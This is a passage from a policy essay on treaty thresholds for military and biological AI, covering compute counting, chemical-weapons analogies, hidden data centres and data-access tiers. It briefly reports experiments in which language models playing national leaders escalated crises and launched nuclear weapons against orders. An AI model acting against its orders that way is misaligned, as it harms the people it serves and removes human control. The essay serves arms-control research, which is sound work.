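For the 10^25-operation model above, the left-hand side is 1.4 × 10^24, so the rule covers it. A developer can no longer avoid the rule by adding text or other unrelated data, because that data does not reduce the operations spent on proteins. The repair also partly solves the problem of units. A developer who packs six DNA letters into one token can still fit more DNA under the threshold, but the count falls because training actually uses fewer operations on the same DNA.

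Galactica would remain uncovered, which may well be right. Taylor and colleagues tested the largest version on facts about the 20 common amino acids, and it got 21% right. On a broader set of biomedical facts it scored 8.0%, slightly below the 8.4% of GPT-3, a general model. Neither test covers protein design, but the results do not suggest that Galactica is a dangerous biological model.

Galactica's count of operations on biological data is more than 40 times higher if "biological data" includes writing about biology as well as sequences. About 30 billion of the model's 106 billion tokens come from databases and preprint servers for biomedical and agricultural research, or from the two sequence databases. These tokens make up 28% of the data and account for about 9 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold. A treaty would have to specify in its text whether such writing counts.

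The repaired rule also covers many models that are not usually considered biological. A domain share of 1% is enough for a model trained with 10^25 operations to reach 10^23, and 0.1% is enough at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Ordinary web pages contain few raw protein sequences, so many of these models might stay below 1%, but their developers would have to search trillions of tokens to find out.

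Adding sequences is becoming easier, too. *TheBioCollection* (2026) is a ready-made set of 52.6 billion tokens on molecules, proteins, genomes and cells for training language models. If all of it counts as domain data, training on it once takes about 9.5 × 10^20 operations for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a hundredth of the threshold. For a model that uses 320 billion, it takes slightly more than the threshold of 10^23. A company that added the collection to the training data of a chatbot of that size, perhaps to help it answer students' questions, would have to report the chatbot even if the collection made up only half a per cent of the data.

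A larger model reaches a threshold on domain operations with less biology data. This is partly reasonable, because a larger model probably learns more from the same data. It is acceptable for a reporting threshold, since developers of such large models usually have other reports to file. But a cap of the same form would forbid the largest general-purpose models from training on more than a small amount of biology data. The count could also understate a model's ability, because it leaves out what the model learns about biology from the rest of its training.

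### The rule for chemical mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with diluted chemicals. It lists chemicals in three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, and requires states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts. A plant may handle a listed chemical only as a small part of a mixture, so the parties had to decide when the mixture counts.

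They chose different percentages for different chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000), from the organisation that carries out the Convention, exempt mixtures with 30% or less of a chemical from Schedule 3 or from part B of Schedule 2. Part A of Schedule 2 contains a few more dangerous chemicals, and the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) are stricter about them:

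- At 1% or less, the state need not declare the mixture.
- Above 1% and up to 10%, the state need not declare it if the yearly amount is below a fixed weight.
- Above 10%, the mixture gets no exemption for low concentration.

NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page from the Indian authority for the Convention, lists the fixed weight as one tonne for most of these chemicals and 10 kilograms for the most tightly controlled one. So in the middle range the rule combines a share with a quantity, and a treaty on AI could do the same with the domain share and the number of domain operations. The model with a 14% share of proteins would be exempt under the 30% limit but not under limits like those for part A.

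A lower limit of 1% would also spare developers from searching for stray sequences, but it would bring back the dilution problem for very large models. A model trained with 10^27 operations and a domain share of 0.9% would be exempt even though it used 9 × 10^24 operations on biology, more than eight times the total for ESM3. The limit makes more sense for chemicals because of what the Convention calls the "ease of recovery" of a chemical from a mixture. Someone who wants to use a chemical that makes up 1% of a mixture generally has to separate it from the other 99%, whereas a model's user can ask about proteins directly, and the other training data may even have made the model better at interpreting the question.

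The parties adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations, Including in Mixtures* in 1999 but did not settle the percentage limits for part A until 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) brought the American limit into line 14 years later. Chemistry changed little in that time, but a percentage chosen for today's AI models could be badly out of date after a decade.

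The comparison is weakest on verification. An inspector can sample a tank and have a laboratory measure its contents. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the OPCW's network of designated laboratories, which must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status. The OPCW (2026) also maintains a central database of analytical data, and experts review new entries before accepting them. Two laboratories in rival countries should therefore find nearly the same percentage in the same sample. The concentration limits for declarations do not depend on what a state intends to do with a chemical, although the Convention's ban on weapons does.

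Protein sequences are the training data most like chemicals, because a program can recognise most of them from the letters alone. Most military data would be harder to classify, even if a verifier could see every file. A description of a software flaw can help someone repair the flaw or exploit it. A highway department or a military planner choosing targets could use the same aerial photograph of a bridge. Two honest inspectors could report domain shares of 5% and 60% for the same collection, depending on what they thought the data were for. Negotiators could reduce such disputes by naming recognisable kinds of data, such as aerial photographs or descriptions of software flaws, instead of purposes, but the rule would then also cover civilian users such as the highway department.

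## Counting the compute and setting the number

Once a treaty defines which models belong to a domain, it needs a rule for adding up their training compute and a threshold for the total. The formula C = 6 × N × D covers a single training run, but most useful models go through several. A developer usually trains a base model on broad data, fine-tunes it on specialised data, and then has it practise tasks and learn from the results. Other models may also have generated part of the training data. The total for the same model can differ by a factor of a thousand depending on which of these steps the treaty counts.

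### What counts as an operation

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register counts this combined step as two operations, as the formula does. A state that counted it as one could train a model with 1.9 × 10^23 operations and declare 9.5 × 10^22, just under a threshold of 10^23.

Chips can also work with longer or shorter numbers. The Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the development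 of AI far more capable than humans. Its rule is stricter and uses either the actual count or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A state would presumably have to double its count if it trained with 32-bit numbers, but could not halve it for using 8-bit numbers.

The Commission lets developers estimate the total by any method that is accurate to within 30%. For example, it calculates from chip time that an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100s at half their rated speed used about 10^23 operations. A 30% margin leaves rival states some room for argument, since a declared 8 × 10^22 operations could really be 1.04 × 10^23, but the choice of which training steps to count leaves them far more.

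### Which training steps count

Commerce's proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The proposal applies its threshold to each training run, whereas the 2023 order applied its thresholds to the model. The definition does not specify where one run ends and the next begins, so a developer could have argued that two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each were separate runs, both under the 10^26 threshold.

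Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the compute used to generate attempts at a task. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, it uses 20 operations to generate attempts for every 6 it uses for learning. A rule that counted only the learning would leave out about three-quarters of the compute.

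The Commission's guidelines go into the most detail. For the largest models, they ask developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

| Step | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Training the base model and fine-tuning it | Yes |
| Making private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
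| Making synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a stronger model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's attempts | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

For models below the systemic-risk level, the EU guidelines count only the operations that contribute directly to changing the parameters. Specialised military models would mostly fall below that level, so negotiators who copied the EU's text would need to use the broader rule for models above it.

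The exception for stronger models matters most for a domain threshold. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation, and it can pass on much of the larger model's skill with little compute. Suppose a state has a lawful general-purpose model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The state has it write 10 billion tokens of worked examples on attacking networks, which takes 10^22 operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these examples takes another 4.2 × 10^20. The total is about a tenth of a 10^23 threshold, although the small model has benefited from a training run 450 times that threshold.

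Counting discarded examples helps a little. If the state kept only one example in ten, generating the full set would take 10^23 operations, and the small model would narrowly exceed the threshold. Counting the larger model's training as well would put every model distilled from it over the threshold, including harmless ones. The state might also buy examples generated by a foreign company's model without knowing how many parameters that model has or how much compute it took to train.

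Heim and Koessler recommend a much simpler rule, which counts only the compute used in the original large training run. They note that scaling laws relate a model's ability to that run, not to later training. Fine-tuning had typically used about 1% as much compute as the original run, and at most about 14%, except for a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used twice as much as its original run. Developers also fine-tune the same base model many times, so recounting for each version would be a heavy burden. These figures date from 2024, before leading developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

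This rule is reasonable for general-purpose models but suits a military threshold poorly. A base model trained on the open web is a civilian product, and it will often become a targeting or cyber-offence model only through fine-tuning. Counting only the original run would leave out the stage the treaty is about. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements after the original run can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They would allow for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower, instead of counting the extra operations.

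### One model under three counting rules

An armed force might take a base model with 17 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of general data with about 10^24 operations, and fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens about attacking networks. The fine-tuning would take about 10^21 operations and cost about $700 at the prices Heim and Koessler assume. The domain threshold in this example is 10^23 operations.

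| Counting rule | Operations counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 1.001 × 10^24 | Ten times the threshold |
| Added training only | 10^21 | A hundredth of the threshold |
| One-third rule | 10^21, compared with 3.3 × 10^23 | Does not count as a new model |

Even if the treaty counts compute over the model's whole training history, it also needs a test for whether the model belongs to the domain. If that test is the domain's share of training data, as in the 2023 order, the treaty must specify which data to include. The model falls outside the threshold whenever the share and the compute are measured over the same period. Over its whole history, the domain share is 0.1%, too low for it to count as primarily a cyber-offence model. Over the fine-tuning alone, the share is 100%, but the compute is far too low.

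A drafter could instead take the compute from the whole training history and the domain share from the fine-tuning. The treaty would then cover this model, but it would also cover the same base model fine-tuned for an afternoon on a few thousand descriptions of software flaws. The previous section's fix, counting only the operations spent on domain data, does not help here. The fine-tuning contributes 10^21 operations, so the total can reach 10^23 only if the base model already had a domain share of about 10%.

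The one-third rule comes from the Commission's guidelines on modified models. A company that changes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the change if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the limit now. The armed force in the example would have to train on 330 times as much data to reach it.

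The rule is meant to decide which company is responsible for a model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later training remains part of the same model. That distinction means little in a treaty, where a state would answer for both the company that trained the base model and the ministry that adapted it. The rule would also allow a state to use up to 3.3 × 10^23 operations for purely military training, three times the domain threshold, as long as it started from this base model.

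A separate limit for fine-tuning would be more practical. Scher and colleagues propose banning further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. They chose a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their general cap by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them but could try to stop large modifications. Even this limit is a hundred times too high to cover the example. A limit of 10^21 would cover it, but eight H100 chips can do that much training in under four days, and a large ministry might have dozens of such runs to declare each year.

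### Does risk rise with compute?

Heim and Koessler give two conditions for a domain threshold, which are that risk rises with compute and that the actors above the threshold are few enough to oversee. These conditions also help in choosing the threshold's value.

In biology, Heim and Koessler distinguish between specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, and language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. They doubt that a threshold suits the specialised tools, because researchers have not established scaling laws for them and data quality matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. The tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. A threshold could make sense for the sequence models, but in 2024 there was little research on how these scale either.

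It is not yet known whether military models meet either condition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the most direct claim about the first condition in an arms control context. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with experience in nuclear monitoring. They accept that compute limits on general-purpose models are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and competition, and suggest limiting only military systems. They hypothesize that compute is more strongly correlated with specific risks in military applications than in AI generally.

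They give no data for this and describe it as a hypothesis for others to test. They call for research on how compute affects the abilities behind autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the relationship proves robust, they propose that states build tamper-resistant systems to monitor the compute each uses for military AI.

The experiments Fujimoto and Benz cite elsewhere in the paper do not fill the gap. In one, five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In another, with 12 newer models, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices such as launching nuclear weapons against orders. These results are good reason to worry about giving models military authority. As Fujimoto and Benz describe them, though, neither experiment measured how the danger changed with training compute,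 and both used general-purpose models.

Military use of general-purpose models is a problem for the proposal. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors are partnering with leading AI companies to use their models. If armed forces mostly adapt commercial models, there may be little separate military training to limit, and limiting the commercial models would bring back the objections that the proposal was meant to avoid.

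Training compute may be less closely related to danger in some military applications. A model that recommends targets to an officer could have the same training compute as one that fires without human approval, but the second is more dangerous. But performance on a narrow military task may be easier to measure than general ability, which could make the effect of compute clearer.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a compute threshold would separate weaker military models from stronger ones. They would train versions of one model on the same kind of data with, say, 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, and test them all on the same military task. If performance kept rising up to 10^23, a threshold in that range would separate them. If it levelled off at 10^21, a threshold of 10^23 would only catch developers who had used more compute than the task required.

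Fujimoto and Benz also recommend that states define prohibited abilities precisely and agree on which parameters, code, training data and logs to show one another. They want humans to keep oversight until states agree on definitions. They also call for research on cooperation between adversaries and on detecting a gradual loss of human control. They take the objections seriously, including the fear that inspections would expose military weaknesses. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify than biology.

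Even with good data on risk, negotiators would need to know how large existing models are. Heim and Koessler describe three places to put a threshold: above the largest existing models, level with them, or below them. A regulator can choose among these for commercial models because developers publish enough to locate the frontier, but no comparable record exists for military models. A state that proposed a number would therefore reveal something about its own programme, and its rival would wonder whether the state had set the number just above its own best model.

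### The numbers in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development internationally, four of which give numerical thresholds for training compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets its ban at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25. None of these thresholds is specific to a military domain.

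The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows at what scale a general-purpose model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for caution. They chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute of strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, and left some room for better algorithms. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state would have to report a training run in advance and hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft does not restrict runs below 10^22, since models of that size had appeared harmless and hobbyists were unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

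A general threshold this low would cover many of the models that a domain threshold is meant to cover. The small code model from the first section, trained with 2.1 × 10^22 operations, would need the inspectors' approval whatever its purpose. Negotiators would not have to decide whether it was a cyber-offence model before examining it.

The draft still distinguishes between domains. It lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which may then go above 10^24. A state therefore has to show that its model belongs to a safe domain, whereas under the 2023 order someone had to show that a model belonged to a dangerous one before the lower number applied. The draft's approach is probably easier to verify, because a state that wants an exception has a reason to give inspectors access to its files. It is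 also far more intrusive, since inspectors would review thousands of ordinary civilian models to find a few military ones, and armed forces would have to show their training data to a rival.

Scher and colleagues argue that fixed numbers have a good record in arms control because they prevent disputes over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. But a training run of 10^23 operations is much less conspicuous than an underground explosion, which shakes the ground, or a battleship, which is hard to hide.

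### The detection floor

A threshold restrains determined cheaters only if a verifier can find the sites where they would cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: stopping prohibited work at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the first of these to become impossible as the threshold falls.

One estimate is that the smallest site a verifier can reliably find uses about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. This estimate rests mainly on a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

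Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, although cryptocurrency mines and smelters can have similar loads. A site with 100 chips uses about 0.1 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of commercial customers use a comparable amount.

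In training, an H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. Dividing a threshold by that speed and by the number of chips gives the time a site would need to reach it:

| Training compute | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 256 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 10^23 | 7 hours | 3 days | 11 days |
| 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 16 weeks |
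| 10^25 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 3 years |
| 10^26 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 31 years |

A site at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could thus exceed a 10^23 threshold in a working day. A site with 256 chips, which draws about a quarter of a megawatt, could do so in 11 days. A cap enforced by satellite alone would have to be much higher. A hidden site with just under 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, so any state willing to wait that long could evade a lower cap. That figure is 300 times the 2023 biological threshold and about 1,500 times the compute of the small code model. A cap at that level would be easier to enforce but would miss most of the specialised models it was meant to stop.

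The floor of 10,000 chips could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it depends on a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Informers might reveal a site that no satellite could identify. Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, saying that the prospects of finding sites with 1,000 chips are "unclear" and that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. But the 10,000-chip estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

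Armed forces can hide compute more easily than companies can, and they have a better excuse for refusing inspections. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them. They might also stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. This is a central problem for a treaty on military models, because the sites that states would most want to exclude are the ones where they are most likely to train those models.

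Tracking the chips could help. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips and the parts they depend on, so Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden sites only to find chips made before the agreement. In the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The two expect most of the rest to be traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A site with 256 chips would need about one in 4,000 of those.

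The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every group of more than 16 H100s to move to a declared site within 120 days. They chose 16 to fit their own thresholds. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A state could therefore exceed a domain cap of 10^23 after about 73 days with a group of chips that the treaty lets it keep undeclared. It could also split a training run across several such groups, which Barnett describes as one of the main ways to evade limits on the size of a site. The draft forbids linking small groups in this way, but a verifier would have to discover the link.

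### Better algorithms and a falling threshold

Even if negotiators agree on a threshold that matches the risk, better algorithms will soon make it too high. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold per year for AI in general, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, the safety margin in Scher and colleagues' draft has already largely gone. A model trained with 10^24 operations at the end of 2026 should be about as capable as one trained in the second half of 2025 with 3 × 10^24, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3.

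These improvements make training much harder to detect. A military model that takes 10^24 operations to train would today need about 960 H100s for 30 days. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold every year, training would take about 110 chips for 30 days after two years, and 12 after four. If it fell sixtyfold, training would take 16 chips after only one year. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models of that ability, while the smallest site that satellites can reliably find would still use about 10 megawatts. Newer chips also perform more operations with the same power, so a site just below 10 megawatts can do more training every year without being reliably detected.

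Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. An improvement that large in a secret military laboratory could make a threshold obsolete before the other side learned of it.

These rates come from AI in general, and military domains may differ. If a targeting model is limited mainly by a shortage of good images, a better algorithm might save less compute. There are also arguments for raising a threshold over time. Heim and Koessler point out that some covered models may turn out to be harmless as knowledge improves, and that cheaper computing brings more small developers above a fixed threshold. Defences may also improve, so that a model that could break into most networks today could break into fewer in a few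 years. They therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

A treaty could slow the fall by restricting research. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable, and Barnett thinks some such restriction would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. A treaty limited to military models would struggle to do this, because armed forces can adopt methods that civilian researchers publish. Barnett adds that states unwilling to open their military data centres may be just as unwilling to open their classified research programmes.

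Otherwise the parties have to keep changing the number. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators review a threshold at least every couple of months. One government could do this, but a treaty body probably could not, since the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took a decade to settle their percentages. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. For military models, each state would have to disclose how much compute its largest model used.

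Scher and colleagues propose a faster procedure. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either state could block approval, which would restore the old threshold. Because algorithms keep improving, a deadlock would weaken the treaty each year. A state with more efficient training methods would have a reason to vote against lowering the threshold.

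Negotiators could reverse that incentive by writing a yearly reduction into the treaty and requiring both states to agree before stopping it. The schedule could not run for long, however, because a threefold reduction each year would lower a threshold of 10^23 operations to about 1.4 × 10^20 after six years, and a single H100 can perform that many in four days.

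## Limiting the data instead of the compute

Once a single chip can finish a training run in a few days, a cap on compute is almost impossible to enforce. But the developer still needs data, and in some fields good data is much scarcer than chips. A treaty could limit the data states use to train their models instead of the compute, or limit both.

### Why data can be the tighter constraint

Many specialised models are small. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, training a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^17 operations, which one A100 can do in about half an hour at its rated speed. A compute threshold that low would be unworkable. But if the billion tokens record the results of laboratory experiments, collecting them may take years. Biology is roughly in this position. Epoch AI thinks progress there depends more on data than on compute, and *Importance of Data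 in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, adds that good, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

Limiting only compute would also leave a gap in a broader treaty, because developers could still make progress through better data and algorithms, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher's 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research include reviews of training data. Better algorithms weaken a data limit too, because they can learn more from the same records, but faster chips do not weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold.

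### Tiers of sensitive data

The most detailed plan for restricting data comes from biosecurity. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it about dangerous viruses. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case to a wider readership in *Science*.

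| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and limits on download rates |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users must prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, in a secure environment |
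| BDL-4 | Enhanced traits, in variants of viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In the secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that a checker has approved. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. Developers who trained a model there on the most hazardous data would not be allowed to take away its parameters. Nobody has shown that existing environments can handle large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that can.

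The controls would apply only to new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, supports this because removing public data would probably be futile and most of the data for future models does not exist yet. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with one of the proposal's authors, puts the restricted share of biological data at about 1%. Yassif leaves open whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

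More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a 2025 conference on biotechnology. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports this as support for the framework by Bloomfield and colleagues, but they describe it as support for data controls in general. Their levels are meant to help design such controls. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, wrote on LinkedIn that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data to leave out and have to "make their best guess" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

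The definitions would need work before a treaty could use similar ones. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet their own restricted levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace such phrases with objective rules that name virus families, kinds of data and quantities. They also assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and the researchers accept that they would have to revise the levels if this worked in general.

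The proposal lets officials lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic reply from the University of Virginia, argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it mattered most. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun to respond. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions without knowing how far the virus would spread, and even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines.

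### A numerical limit

The US Justice Department uses counts. Its rule on bulk data, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule prohibits or restricts deals that would give countries such as China, Russia and Iran access to data on more than:

- 100 people, for human genomes
- 1,000 people, for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans
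- 1,000 devices, for locations accurate to within 1,000 metres
- 10,000 people, for health or financial records
- 100,000 people, for linked identifiers such as a name and a passport number

The count adds up all deals between the same two parties over the previous 12 months. Anonymised and encrypted data count in full. If a dataset combines several categories, the lowest of their limits applies. The rule also covers any amount of location data from listed government sites.

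One of the rule's examples concerns an AI chatbot trained on Americans' health data. If users can get the chatbot to reproduce the data, its developer may not sell chatbot access to a parent company in a country of concern. Because the prohibition depends on whether the data can be reproduced, it would apparently not cover a model that had learned useful patterns from the same data but could not repeat any of it.

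Counting people makes sense for privacy but only loosely measures how useful the data is for training. A phone that reports its position every minute produces about 526,000 location points a year. A buyer could collect 526 million points in a year from 1,000 phones without exceeding the limit, but would exceed it by collecting a single point from each of 1,001 phones.

### Leaving data out of training

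Developers can also keep sensitive data out of a model. Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. For the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

Both exclusions had a measurable effect. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans, although the model did well on bacterial and human proteins. ESM3's developers compared their open model with one trained with the same compute but no exclusions. With the exclusions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.17 instead of 0.28 on viral proteins, and 0.45 instead of 0.46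 on other proteins.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the exclusion of viral proteins at five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Without the exclusion, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.196. When the researchers left out viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, the gain was 99% as large with the exclusion as without it. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost no change.

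These results are a good reason to consider data as well as compute. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations by the formula whether or not its training data included viral proteins. Both versions would therefore fall on the same side of any compute threshold. However, later fine-tuning on the excluded kind of data can restore the abilities the model lost.

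Limiting the data can also weaken the model. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the main option as excluding "large swaths of data", and notes that state-of-the-art AI uses all the data available. An armed force that expects its rival to use everything has less reason than a company to accept a weaker model for the sake of safety.

### Who holds the data

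Biologists get much of their data from shared databases. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI has information on training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, 93 used UniProt and 38 used GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences. The organisations that run such databases could ask users to identify themselves and refuse downloads. But a state that intercepts radio calls, films with its own drones or collects software exploits holds the data itself, so under a tier system it would decide its own access.

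A treaty could still use tiers to forbid states from passing their most sensitive data to allies, contractors or armed groups. Scher lists the non-proliferation of data among the measures that could support a halt. Such a ban might slow the spread of capable models to other countries, but it would not restrain the state that owns the data. Outsiders would also struggle to tell what that state's models could do. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological models, warns of this uncertainty wherever a state controls the training data. States would be least willing to show inspectors the records in the highest tier.

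The bulk data rule has a similar limitation, because it governs deals between two parties and exempts the US government's official business. Its zero limit for listed places might be worth copying. Two rivals could agree not to train models on any images of each other's nuclear command posts, without having to negotiate how many images to allow. However, they would have to name the sites, and a model might learn much the same thing from images of similar buildings elsewhere.

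Data exclusion is hardest to apply to models built for military use, partly because military data is harder to classify than biological sequences. More fundamentally, Evo 2's developers did not want the ability they gave up, whereas a targeting model cannot be built without targeting data. Exclusion makes more sense for general-purpose models that companies sell to armed forces. A company could leave out data on attacking networks, and the buyer would have to supply its own.

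Limiting only new data would also work differently between rivals, because it would favour whichever state already had the larger archive. As with the outbreak exception, states would want to suspend the limit in a war, which is when they collect the most footage and have the most use for it.

A state can also make its own data. EvolutionaryScale began with 2.78 billion natural proteins for the open version of ESM3 and used synthetic data to raise the number of sequences to 3.15 billion, an increase of 13%. An armed force could probably expand a set of images by much more, since a program can draw the same tank from any angle and in any weather, and label it automatically. If a treaty limited only collected data, states would simulate more, but if it also limited simulated data, verifiers would have to count data that a computer can produce and delete overnight. Bloomfield and colleagues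 do include some computed data in BDL-1, which covers both measured and predicted structures of viral proteins.

### Units for a military data limit

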